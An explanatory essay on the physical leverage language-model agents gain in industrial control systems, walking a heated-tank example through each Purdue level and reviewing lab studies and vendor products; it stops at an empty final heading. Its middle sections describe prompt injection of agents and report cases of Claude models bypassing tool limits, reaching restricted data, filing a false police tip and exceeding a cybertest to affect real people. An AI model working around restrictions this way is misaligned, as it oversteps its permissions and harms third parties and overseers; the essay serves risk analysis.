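# How much physical leverage a language model gains when connected to industrial control systems

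## How an industrial plant is controlled, layer by layer

An industrial control system consists of the computers, instruments and networks that run a physical process, such as refining oil, treating water or generating electricity. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 security guide, defines OT as any programmable system or device that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. This includes systems in railways and the heating of large buildings, as well as in factories.

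Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting large language models to industrial control equipment. An intruder can also use a model to send commands to a plant. In both cases, the model's physical effect depends on where its commands enter the plant and what lies between that point and the valves and motors. Several layers of computers separate a company's planning office from the plant's equipment, and each layer accepts different commands and works at a different speed. Engineers usually number these layers from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (company-wide business systems) and call them the Purdue levels.

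A single heated tank can illustrate every layer of control. Suppose a food factory keeps 2,000 litres of water at 60 °C for washing equipment. Steam runs through a coil inside the tank, and a valve on the steam pipe controls how much steam flows. Workers draw off hot water at irregular times and cold water replaces it, so the right valve opening keeps changing.

### The control loop: levels 0 and 1

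The thermometer and the steam valve sit at level 0. The thermometer is a sensor, which turns a physical property into a signal, very often an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the instrument covers 0 to 100 °C, a temperature of 60 °C becomes 13.6 milliamps. A broken wire gives no current, so the fault is easy to distinguish from a cold tank. The valve is an actuator, a device that acts on the process when it receives a command.

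At level 1 a controller links the two. In most factories this is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs one control program over and over. The program subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint, the target value of 60 °C, and computes a valve opening from the difference. The usual formula is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

*u*(*t*) = *K*p · *e*(*t*) + *K*i · ∫*e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*d · d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

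Here *u* is the valve opening and *e* is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the present error. Alone, it would usually leave the tank slightly too cool, so the second term adds up past error until the gap closes. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot. Engineers pick the three constants when they tune the loop.

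The steam warms the water, the warmer water changes the thermometer's signal, and the program computes again, forming a closed loop. In an open loop, the valve would stay at a fixed opening regardless of the temperature.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, a paper on proving control programs correct, set out the PLC's working cycle, or scan, step by step:

1. The PLC copies all its sensor inputs into memory at once. This snapshot stays frozen for the rest of the scan.
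2. The program runs from beginning to end on the snapshot and writes its results into a second block of memory.
3. The PLC copies that second block to the output modules, which drive the valve.
4. The PLC handles network messages, updates its diagnostics and resets a watchdog timer, a countdown that expires only if the program hangs.

Then the cycle starts again. One round typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

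Because of this order, a new setpoint from the network ordinarily changes a number in the PLC's memory, and the valve moves only after the program has run with that number. If an engineer has written a ceiling of 70 °C into the program, it blocks a request for 80 °C. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a paper on testing PLC programs written by language models, notes that program blocks retain internal state between scans and that timers depend on elapsed time. The same thermometer signal can therefore produce different outputs at different times, for instance when a warning goes off only after the water has been too hot for thirty seconds.

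Water heats slowly. Warming 2,000 litres by one degree takes about 8.4 megajoules. If the coil delivers 100 kilowatts at full steam flow, this takes 84 seconds, during which a PLC with a 50-millisecond scan recalculates the valve opening nearly 1,700 times. Pressures and motor speeds can change far faster than water temperature. NIST notes that some systems need their computing as close to the sensors and actuators as possible, because the delay from a longer route would disrupt control.

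### The operator's screen: level 2

The supervisory system sits above the controllers and consists of the software and screens people use to watch the process and change its targets. The operator's display, or human-machine interface (HMI), shows the tank as a drawing with its temperature, setpoint and valve opening. Plants on a single site, such as refineries, tend to use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a central supervisor sends setpoints to many local controllers. Pipelines, power grids and water networks, whose equipment is far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). NIST describes one SCADA layout in which the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed.

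The data an operator sees can therefore be some seconds older than the data the PLC is using. If the link between the PLC and the supervisory system fails, the PLC normally keeps using the last setpoint it received, so the tank stays at 60 °C but nobody can see its temperature.

An operator can change the loop's mode as well as its setpoint. In automatic mode, the PLC computes the valve opening. In manual mode, the operator sets the opening directly and the loop stops adjusting it, so the temperature drifts with changes in the steam and cold water. Many loops also have a cascade mode, in which the setpoint comes from another loop. For example, the tank's temperature loop might set the target for a second loop that regulates steam flow.

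An alarm alerts the operator that a value has crossed a limit, such as 65 °C. The operator acknowledges it and decides what to do. The alarm does not operate any equipment. Other equipment, such as a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors and logic, stops a dangerous process without waiting for a person.

Nearly all traffic between the levels consists of reads and writes. A read copies a value, such as the tank's temperature, without affecting the process, while a write replaces a value, such as the setpoint, and the process changes in response. A program that can only read might still mislead an operator with a wrong summary, but it can't heat the water unless the operator acts. The same cable often carries both reads and writes, in which case software permissions determine whether a program can write.

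Writes also differ in how much of the control system they can change. Operating authority is permission to change a setpoint or a mode within the existing control program. Engineering authority is permission to change the program itself, its limits or its configuration. Someone with engineering authority could remove the 70 °C ceiling, which would then no longer apply to later setpoints. Engineers usually do such work from a dedicated workstation, which in NIST's example of a SCADA control centre shares a local network with the operators' screens.

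### Production and planning: levels 3 to 5

Level 3 systems manage the whole site. They schedule batches, store recipes, track maintenance and laboratory results, and keep the historian, a database of past measurements. For the tank, a level 3 recipe might specify 60 °C for one product's cleaning cycle and 50 °C for another's, and the schedule sets when each begins. Level 4 covers business planning, using enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to handle orders, stock and deliveries. Level 5 extends this planning across the whole company.

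Higher layers respond more slowly. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page from an industry body for data exchange in automation, lists response times of under a second for automatic control, seconds to days for level 3, and days to months for level 4. The meaning of "real time" changes too, from information available a few seconds after the event at level 3 to figures that arrive daily or within a few hours of a shift's end at level 4.

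| Purdue level | Systems | In the heated tank | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve | Continuous |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Computation of the valve opening | 1–100 milliseconds |
| 2 | Supervisory system | Operator's screen, setpoint, mode, alarms | Under a second to about a minute |
| 3 | Site production systems | Recipe, schedule, stored temperatures | Seconds to days |
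| 4 and 5 | Business planning, company-wide networks | The customer order behind the batch | Days to months |

An order entered at level 4 becomes a line in the schedule, then a recipe, then a setpoint, and finally a valve opening that lets steam into the coil. The planner who enters the order cannot set the valve and may not know that the tank exists.

### Where the numbering comes from

Theodore Williams and colleagues developed the Purdue model in the 1990s, in a consortium of companies and Purdue University that worked on computer-integrated manufacturing. The International Society of Automation (ISA) built its ISA-95 standard on their work. Monchinski, in *The ISA-95 Enterprise-Control System Integration standards*, dates the standard's first publication to 2000 and recalls that the committee wanted to make joining business software to control systems cheaper and less prone to failure.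 The committee grouped operations into levels by their common time horizons. The standard is still mainly about the boundary between production and business, and the newest edition of its first part, ISA's *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (2025), covers the interface between levels 3 and 4.

Security specialists later adopted the levels as a map for dividing networks, and the numbering shifted. ISA reserves level 0 for the physical process and puts sensors and valves at level 1, PLCs at level 2 and SCADA at level 3. The security version puts field devices at level 0, PLCs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2. The table uses the security version, as does *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, December 2025 guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC. "An AI system at level 2" can therefore refer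 to a controller in one document and to an operator's screen in another.

### Buffer zones, gateways and the cloud

NIST advises plant owners to group their devices into levels or zones and use firewalls to allow connections only between adjacent ones. An office computer at level 4 should then have no direct connection to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. Many owners also add a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and plant networks. Servers in the DMZ hold copies of plant data, so a planner can look up last week's tank temperatures without the office network connecting to the plant's own historian.

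A one-way gateway is a stricter device, built so that data can pass through it in only one direction. NIST gives the example of one between levels 2 and 3, which may protect the lower levels from an intrusion higher up. If the gateway passes data only upwards, no write can reach the lower levels through it, whatever permissions the software grants. Most boundaries rely on firewalls, which are only as strict as their rules. NIST finds that plants vary considerably in how they handle traffic leaving the control network, and it urges owners to restrict outgoing connections as tightly as incoming ones.

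Newer equipment can bypass some of these levels. The "industrial internet of things" consists of sensors and machines that use internet connections. Its designers divide it into three tiers instead of the Purdue levels: an edge tier near the equipment, a platform tier that may run in a cloud data centre, and an enterprise tier for business applications. Data can travel up these tiers and commands can travel down. For example, a heated tank with a networked thermometer and a gateway box could send its readings straight to a cloud service, bypassing levels 2 and 3, and a business application could send back a new setpoint by the same route. Remote sites often have another connection that technicians use for diagnostics and repairs. NIST judges that the spread of ordinary IT into plants leaves OT with "significantly less isolation" than its predecessors had.

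Despite all this, CISA and ASD's ACSC call the model "still a widely accepted framework", and Monchinski answers critics by saying that the levels were always logical boundaries. That defence is fair, but it limits how useful the levels are for judging security, because a level describes what a system does and gives little indication of which other systems can reach it. To find out what could write to the tank's setpoint, an engineer has to trace the actual connections.

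### Language-model agents

A large language model takes in text and generates text, so it cannot move anything in a plant by itself. An agent is a model running in a software loop that gives it a goal and a list of tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that reads the tank's temperature and one that writes its setpoint. The model outputs a function's name and values, ordinary program code carries out the call, and the result is added to the model's input, which it uses to choose the next action. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) lists database queries, simulations and PLC commands among the tasks that a model can pass to such code. The tools are the first limit on what the agent can do, so an agent whose only tool reads a temperature cannot write a setpoint.

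A PLC also reads, computes, acts and reads again, but much faster than a language model. At Imperial College London, Vyas and Mercangöz had OpenAI models regulate two small laboratory heaters, holding their average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the real hardware, the agent took an average of 34 seconds to settle on an action, with individual times ranging from 11 to 73 seconds. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the readings no longer matched what the model had expected, and the extra rounds of correction added to the delay. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be faster. But even a one-second reply would span at least ten scans of a typical PLC.

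Such delays hardly matter for the water tank, which warms by 0.4 °C in 34 seconds of full steam, but they are too long for controlling a fast pressure loop. An agent therefore fits best at level 2 and above, with the PLC running the fast loops below. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which agents respond to plant events as they happen. A digital twin, a software model that mirrors the equipment, mediates between the agents and the machines.

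## What counts as physical leverage

Suppose the owner of the food factory gives an agent a tool that writes the heated tank's setpoint, and the agent writes 80 °C. Four things have to be true before the water gets hotter. The agent needs network access so that its message can reach the PLC. It needs permission from the software at the other end to write as well as read. The PLC has to accept the command by storing the number where the control program will use it. Finally, the command has to affect the process, which means steam must flow and warm the water enough to matter.

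Any of these can be true while the next is false. If the control program contains the 70 °C ceiling, the PLC may store the setpoint of 80 °C but heat the water only to 70 °C. If the steam boiler is off for repairs, the PLC accepts any setpoint, but the water stays cold. The agent's tool would return the same "write successful" message in both cases because it checks only that the PLC received the number.

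Physical leverage is the size, speed, duration and reversibility of the physical change that an agent's commands could cause, given everything that constrains them, including limits, safety systems and operators. It covers what the agent could cause, whether or not it does. A related idea in control theory is the reachable set, which contains every state a system can reach under a permitted set of inputs. Leverage is how far that set extends from the state the process would have been in without the agent's commands, when those constraints are in place.

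Leverage is narrower than risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC use NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Leverage limits how large the consequences can be but doesn't determine how likely they are. An agent that could drain a reservoir but almost certainly never will has a lot of leverage but may pose little risk.

### Five dimensions

Measuring leverage means comparing what equipment does with an agent's commands to what it would have done without them. For a tank's temperature, call these *x*(*t*) and *x*₀(*t*), so the deviation is *d*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *x*₀(*t*). When the agent adjusts the tank only once a month, the baseline *x*₀ is the path the temperature was already following. There is no such path if the agent has set the temperature every day for a year, so an engineer has to choose a reference, such as the recipe's 60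 °C.

| Dimension | What it measures | In the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The largest deviation the commands can cause | 10 °C upwards, because of the ceiling |
| Speed | How quickly the deviation grows | About 0.7 °C a minute at full steam |
| Duration | How long the deviation lasts | Until someone restores the setpoint and the water cools |
| Reversibility | What it takes to undo the change | Swapping about 330 litres for cold water at 10 °C |
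| Reach | How many units or sites change at once | One tank, or every tank that uses the recipe |

The speed of a deviation depends more on the equipment than on the command. Once the steam valve is fully open, a higher setpoint cannot heat the water any faster, because the coil delivers at most 100 kilowatts. Speed matters mainly relative to response time. The tank takes about seven minutes to go from 60 °C to the alarm at 65 °C and another seven to reach the ceiling, so an operator has time to step in. If a deviation is complete within two seconds, only automatic equipment can stop it.

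The change lasts even after the agent is disconnected, because the PLC keeps its last setpoint. The tank would stay at 70 °C until someone noticed and restored the old value.

Reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests, because a command can have consequences that no later command can undo, even if the measured quantity recovers. Suppose the agent lowers the setpoint to 50 °C for an afternoon. Once the setpoint is corrected, the water returns to 60 °C within a quarter of an hour if nobody draws any off. But workers have washed equipment in cooler water all afternoon, and the factory may have to throw away the food it made on that equipment. Someone who saw only the temperature record would think the episode was minor.

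Reach can change the kind of effect as well as its extent. If one of a factory's two tanks is unusable for an hour, the factory can use the other, but a single change to a shared recipe cools both and leaves no spare. Physical limits can also limit the effect of reach. Ten tanks heating at full steam need a megawatt in total, so a boiler that can supply only 600 kilowatts will heat each tank more slowly than it would heat one alone.

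### Advice, overwritten values and stops

A model with no write access can still have leverage. If an operator always enters the setpoint it recommends, the temperature of the tank depends on the recommendation, so the model passes the test of the two histories. The operator slows changes to the pace of reading and typing, but may also widen the range of things the model can affect. For example, an operator who trusts a recommendation can turn a hand valve that isn't connected to any network, which an agent whose only tool changes one setpoint can't do.

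A thermometer also has leverage in this sense, since operators act on its readings, and engineers treat it that way when they install a second thermometer to check the first. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly propose training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. The agencies separate "passive" systems, whose recommendations go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes, from "active" ones that influence control directly, where problems can escalate before operators notice. The distinction is sound as far as speed is concerned, but it doesn't settle how much leverage a passive system has. One of their examples, a system with read-only access that recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance, can shut down a machine if the staff always follow its recommendations.

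An advisory model's physical leverage depends on how often operators would follow advice they should reject. A record of smooth operation does not show this, even if operators have always followed the model's advice. An operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations may have checked all of them or none, and only a bad recommendation would reveal which.

In the next case the model can write a value, but the controller replaces it a moment later. Suppose the loop is in automatic mode and the agent writes "fully open" into the PLC's memory as the position of the steam valve. The value arrives at the end of a scan, and in the next scan the program replaces it with its own valve opening before the PLC copies anything to the valve. Even if the agent's value held for one 50-millisecond scan, full steam would add 5 kilojoules and warm the water by less than a thousandth of a degree. The agent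 has practically no leverage here, even though it had access and permission and the PLC accepted the command.

This verdict depends on the process, though. Some programs respond to a brief signal by making a lasting change of state. With an ordinary start button, for example, the operator presses it for a moment and the motor runs until something stops it. In such a program, a value that lasted for a single scan may have a long effect. How long a value stays in memory is therefore a poor measure of duration, and an engineer has to look at what the equipment does afterwards.

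A model that can only stop equipment has little physical leverage only when the equipment is safe while stopped and easy to restart. This is roughly true of the heated tank. With the steam shut off, the water cools as workers use it, and somebody turns the steam back on. But some equipment keeps people safe by running, such as a ventilation fan in a tunnel or the pumps that keep up pressure in a town's water mains. There, the leverage of a stop is as large as the service it interrupts. One write can also stop a machine that takes hours to inspect, warm up and restart. CISA and ASD's ACSC list false alarms from AI among the causes of unnecessary downtime, and count safety risks as well as financial losses among the results.

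### Who or what directs the authority

An agent can use the same permission to write a setpoint for quite different purposes. The purpose affects how likely the agent is to cause the largest possible change, but not how large that change is.

The simplest source of trouble is a model that makes mistakes. A language model can hallucinate, or generate a plausible but false statement, such as a temperature that no sensor measured. It can also misread a correct value or apply a rule from a different plant. These errors are not chosen to cause the most harm, so many will be harmless or obvious. They can still be widespread if one company runs the same model at all its sites. Because a model's output usually includes some randomness, the same error may not occur at every site, and a test at one site may not reveal it.

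Planted text can also misdirect a model that is working properly. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. Willison (2026) gives the example of a chat assistant that can see a user's private information and open web pages. Hostile instructions on a page could get the assistant to leak the information. In a plant, the instructions might be in a maintenance note or a supplier's document. Whoever wrote them needs no connection to the control network, because the agent already has one.

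How often prompt injection works varies with the model and the setting. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a researcher named Rehberger used text on a web page to redirect a coding agent. He tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of the attempts. Fifteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and Rehberger called the results "not comprehensive". The trials involved no industrial equipment, but they show that the attack can succeed repeatedly. Prompt injection doesn't give an agent new tools, however, so an attacker who hijacks an agent that can write only one setpoint can change only that setpoint.

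A malicious user gives the model harmful instructions openly. This user may be an employee with a valid login, or an intruder who has stolen a login or brought their own model. Unlike a mistaken model, a malicious user looks for the commands that do the most damage and tries again after a failure, so the upper limit of the agent's leverage is a realistic forecast of what they will attempt. The model may refuse to help, but the plant's own limits have to hold even if it complies.

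The last source needs no bad intent from anybody. A model that cannot finish its task in the permitted way may find another way. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an account of such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
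- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

All of this involved websites and other computer systems on the internet, not industrial plants. Some sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) says the disclosures prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found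 the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and called most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Two weeks later the company examined a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

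Anthropic reviewed earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests and found that its models' misaligned actions had stayed within attempts to solve the assigned exercises, and that in some cases the models had tried to stop the task. It thought such actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October cases weaken that reassurance somewhat, since filling in web forms is an everyday task. In the same review, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Developers often test plant agents on a simulation first. If a plant agent behaved the same way, its owner could not count on it to be more cautious with real equipment.

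The link-shortening cases are probably the most instructive for an engineer, because in them the model used a tool to get past that tool's own limit. A plant owner who regards an agent's list of tools as a complete account of what it can do may therefore underestimate the agent.

### Does more access mean more leverage?

It is tempting to judge an agent's leverage by counting its connections. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

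1. More network access lets an agent reach more devices.
2. An agent can write to the devices that it reaches.
3. A device carries out what the agent writes.
4. When a device carries out a command, the process changes.
5. More such changes add up to a larger physical effect.
6. Therefore more access means more leverage.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but some connections reach only copies of data. A server in the buffer zone may hold a month of tank temperatures with no route to the tank. Premise 2 is false wherever the agent can only read. Anthropic's cases are a reason to check this by testing the connection rather than relying on the owner's list of permissions, which may be out of date or incomplete. Premise 3 is false at the 70 °C ceiling, and also in cascade mode, where another loop supplies the setpoint and a number from the agent has no effect.

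The fourth premise fails less obviously. If the tank is at 40 °C and the steam valve is already fully open, raising the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C changes nothing until the water nears 60. A write can succeed without having a lasting physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of agents on PLCs, scores the two as separate stages, and some models passed every stage except the last. The fifth premise fails because access is often redundant, and five routes to the same setpoint heat the water no faster than one.

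In an otherwise unchanged plant, giving an agent more access never lowers the upper limit of its leverage. Let *A* be the set of commands open to the agent and *R*(*A*) the set of physical states it can reach with them. If *B* contains every command in *A* and some others, then *R*(*B*) contains everything in *R*(*A*), because the agent can leave the extra commands unused. More access may not raise the limit either, and we can't infer from this argument how much leverage each added permission provides, since one added permission to write could matter more than a thousand added permissions to read.

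The condition "otherwise unchanged" is hard to meet. An owner who grants an agent write access may add new limits the same day, which could leave the agent with less leverage than before. The agent's leverage also increases if an engineer removes the 70 °C ceiling from the tank's program, even though the network and the agent's access stay the same.

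## What an agent can command at each level

An agent in the food factory could work at any level from the purchasing office down to the steam valve. Its level would determine what it could read and change, and which people and equipment stood between its command and the hot water. An engineer can compare the levels by their worst ordinary outcome, meaning the worst result of one plausible but wrong command while the plant's other safeguards work as designed.

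So far, the lower levels have mostly used other kinds of AI. When CISA and ASD's ACSC listed uses of AI by Purdue level in December 2025, they put language models at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. At levels 0 to 3, the agencies expected mainly predictive models, which estimate a quantity or flag an unusual reading. Laboratory experiments had already used language models below level 4, and some 2026 products do too.

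### Planning and purchasing (levels 4 and 5)

At the top level, an agent could read customer orders, stock levels, suppliers' prices and summaries of each site's output. It could change purchase orders, delivery dates and production targets. In June, Siemens (2026) announced Intelligence Center X, which applies agents to a manufacturer's company-wide data and workflows, with people in the loop.

None of these commands operates equipment directly. A purchase order takes days to have a physical effect, and a buyer, a supplier, a warehouse clerk and a production planner may all handle it first. Suppose the factory uses 400 kilograms of detergent a week and the agent misreads a unit and orders 40. The water stays at 60 °C, but by the following week the staff have no detergent to wash the equipment with, and production stops. Such a stoppage is roughly the worst ordinary outcome at these levels,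 and it could affect every site the agent buys for. Problems in office systems can also lead a company to shut down its own equipment, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021 after ransomware hit its business computers.

Network defence software has a shorter route to the plant than other software at these levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC include automatic defence of both office and plant networks among the uses of levels 4 and 5. Such software may need permission to cut connections. If it mistakenly cut the one between the PLC and the operator's screen, the operator could no longer monitor the tank from that screen.

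### Recipes, schedules, maintenance and records (level 3)

If an agent changes the cleaning temperature in a recipe from 60 to 50 °C, the change takes effect when the next batch starts and the production system sends the new setpoint to the PLC. The PLC then holds the tank at 50 °C as accurately as it held 60. The operator's screen shows a measurement that matches the setpoint, so an alarm that compares the two doesn't go off. Someone has to recognize that 50 is wrong, and in a well-run factory that would be the quality manager who approves recipe changes. If the manager misses it, the next check may be a laboratory result that arrives after the food has left the line.

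A schedule can do harm even when every value in it is normal. An agent that reorders the day's batches to save steam might put a nut-free product straight after one that contains nuts, with too short a wash in between. The scheduling software may have a rule against this, or a shift supervisor may spot it, but the steam valve, the PLC and the alarms would all work normally and give no sign of the mistake.

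Technicians carry out maintenance orders by hand, so an agent that writes these orders can affect machines that have no network connection. It could read vibration measurements and repair histories, then open, postpone or close jobs. Postponing is probably the most dangerous, because it causes no change that a sensor would detect. If the agent postpones an overdue test of a steam shut-off valve, the tank may run normally for months before someone needs the valve and finds that it sticks.

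The historian controls nothing directly. Most agents would only read it, to answer questions about past operations or to predict failures. An agent that could also alter its records might mislead engineers who use them to set alarm limits, and skew any predictive model trained on them. Read access also carries risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted effect on a plant.

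Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have tried using language model agents to carry out written tasks on physical equipment. Yuchen Xia's thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, covers two versions of the system, both on a laboratory production line whose modules transport, process, test and store workpieces. The line's digital twin described each module's functions in text and passed the agents' calls on to the equipment.

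In the first version, a user typed a task and a manager agent wrote a plan for it. Operator agents then broke the plan into functions that the modules could carry out. The agents ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For 44 of 50 tasks, they produced a plan that ran without error and did what the user wanted. But the agents finished the plan before anything moved, so they could not respond if a part went missing halfway.

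In the second version, software turned signals from the PLCs into short written events, and the agents chose each command in response to the latest events. Xia compared the models' commands with reference answers in 100 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 81 of them. It made no mistakes in routine operation, but in exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors, it was right only 41 per cent of the time (13 of about 32 cases). In one exception, where a conveyor had failed to move forward, the reference answer was to alert a supervisor, but a model ordered the conveyor to run backwards to clear a possible jam.

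That mistake is an example of a bad but ordinary command. A human rater gave the model's reasoning three points out of five, so the command was a fairly sensible guess. On a real production line, it might also damage a workpiece or injure someone who had reached in to look.

Xia then fine-tuned the models, training them further on recorded pairs of events and commands, and GPT-4o matched all 100 answers. This is a strong result for exceptions already recorded but weaker evidence about new ones, and Xia recommends such training only when engineers know well enough what inputs the model will receive. After the same training, a model from the French company Mistral improved from 34 to 61 per cent on routine cases but fell from 19 to 9 per cent on exceptions. People monitored the line throughout, and Xia concludes that they still need to. Newer models would probably handle more of the exceptions,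 though the conveyor case depended more on knowing when to call someone than on intelligence.

### Setpoints, modes and alarms (level 2)

At level 2 an agent could read everything the operator sees and change most of what the operator can change. A new setpoint usually reaches the PLC within seconds, and the valve starts to move at the next scan. How quickly the process responds after that depends on the equipment. The limits in the PLC's program, the operator at the screen and the separate safety system could each prevent a dangerous command from causing an accident.

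For the heated tank, the control mode matters more than the setpoint. In automatic mode, the 70 °C ceiling on the setpoint holds whatever number the agent writes. In manual mode, that ceiling has no effect, so a steam valve left fully open would heat the water past 70 °C. But going from 60 °C to boiling would take 56 minutes, and the alarm at 65 °C would sound after seven minutes. As long as somebody responds to the alarm, the worst ordinary outcome is therefore a spoiled batch or an emergency shutdown of one unit.

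Permission to handle alarms therefore deserves as much care as permission to write setpoints. An agent that acknowledges alarms to spare a busy operator moves no equipment, but if it acknowledges the 65 °C alarm, the operator may never look at the tank and so lose most of an hour's warning.

In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) gave a model much of an operator's authority over a real machine. Their agent connects through OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial devices. One tool reads a value, another overwrites it, and a third raises or lowers it by an amount or a percentage. The third tool calculates the new value, so the model only has to pick the right tool and fill in the numbers.

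The agent first ran on a test PLC with four values: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Five models each received the same 50 commands. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 correctly, GPT-5 mini 49, and two models with downloadable weights 45 each. Most of the errors were lost minus signs, so a model asked to lower a value raised it by the same amount. In the water tank, a request to lower the setpoint from 60 °C to 50 °C would instead raise it to 70 °C. In three cases a model ran the same tools twice, and in one of these the motor speed rose by double the intended amount.

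At a success rate of 96 per cent, an operator who made 50 changes in a shift would get two of them wrong, perhaps in the wrong direction. The scoring also counted it as an error when GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation before acting. That makes sense as a measure of convenience, but asking would often be the best response on a machine that can hurt somebody.

Hofmann and colleagues then moved the agent to a deployed industrial machine in which a robot arm sprays polymer onto bundles of wire. One model transcribes a worker's speech, and a second, Qwen3-VL-8B, chooses the tools. Both run on a local computer. The agent can change settings such as the coating's length, how fast the robot applies it and the spraying pressure. It can also start a complete sequence, such as cleaning the nozzle or coating a bundle, by writing the sequence's name into a value that the PLC recognises. The PLC then sends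 the matching job to the robot.

That last permission gives the agent more leverage than any of the settings, because one short piece of text sets a robot arm moving. But the agent can only pick from sequences engineers have defined, and it doesn't steer the arm. The success rates from the test PLC don't carry over to this machine, which uses a smaller model than either of the two that reached 45. Hofmann and colleagues mention human approval only as a possible addition.

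### What vendors' products let a model write

The large automation vendors launched agents in 2026. Most either advise the operator or work on a copy of the plant's configuration, so a person still makes the change that reaches the equipment.

Emerson (2026) introduced five agents in July for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants. They help with operating sequences, alarms, control loops, maintenance and the causes of faults. Emerson says they work in the background and recommend improvements, while operators "always retain command". Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant in March after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. It combines past and live data so that operators can foresee unsafe situations and lost production. The leverage of both products depends on how readily operators act on their output.

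Siemens gives a model limited engineering authority. Its Eigen Engineering Agent, which Siemens (2026) put on sale in April, plans and carries out automation engineering tasks, at first for factory machines. In November Siemens extended it to SIMATIC PCS 7, a distributed control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Engineers usually copy data on thousands of sensors, valves and pumps from spreadsheets into the control system by hand. The agent turns the spreadsheets into control modules and fills in details such as alarm limits and units.

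The agent works in an engineering environment separate from the running plant. Engineers review the results and decide what to transfer, using their usual tests and approvals, and equipment responds only after that process is complete. The drawback is that there is so much to review. One wrong alarm limit among thousands of correct ones is easy to approve, and the error would then stay in the plant until the alarm failed to sound when it should.

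With Ignition, a widely used supervisory software package, the customer decides what a model can write to the control system. Inductive Automation, which makes Ignition, announced a module in September 2025 that connects models to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling outside tools (Inductive Automation, 2025). According to *MCP Module Early Access*, the trial version contains no ready-made tools. Customers write a script for each tool, which runs when the model calls that tool. A script that accepts any value for any setpoint would give the model most of an operator's authority.

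About 80 per cent of the early users who answered Inductive Automation's survey wanted help with building projects, such as writing scripts and designing screens. Analysis and troubleshooting came next. An outside developer, nodeblue-ai, offers a separate connector for Ignition that can read live values but can't write them unless the owner deliberately enables its writing tools. The developer warns in the instructions that these tools can "actuate real equipment".

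Honeywell's Experion Cognition goes further than its Operations Assistant. Honeywell (2026) introduced the platform in June, promised "recommendations and automated decisions", and described a live proof of concept at Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms with Borouge pilot* reports that Honeywell planned to sell the platform from the third quarter of 2026. Honeywell says that in early pilots the platform could predict abnormal events five to ten minutes before the alarms.

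Honeywell's Experion Cognition can replace a drifting sensor's readings with a calculated value without an operator, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*. A sensor agent looks for readings that have frozen or drifted but are still within their normal limits, which ordinary alarms would miss. The platform includes a small language model that runs on a computer at the plant, with no internet connection. However, the sensor agent may rely on other kinds of machine learning, so the example doesn't necessarily show what Honeywell lets a language model do unattended.

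An agent that can replace a sensor's value can change the water temperature without changing the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 60 °C and the tank's thermometer drifts until it reads 3 °C too low. The PLC would then heat the water to 63 °C. An accurate substitute value prevents this, but a substitute that is 3 °C too low causes the same error, and the loop looks normal on the screen. The 70 °C ceiling wouldn't catch the error because it limits the setpoint, not the water temperature.

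### Controller values and field devices (levels 1 and 0)

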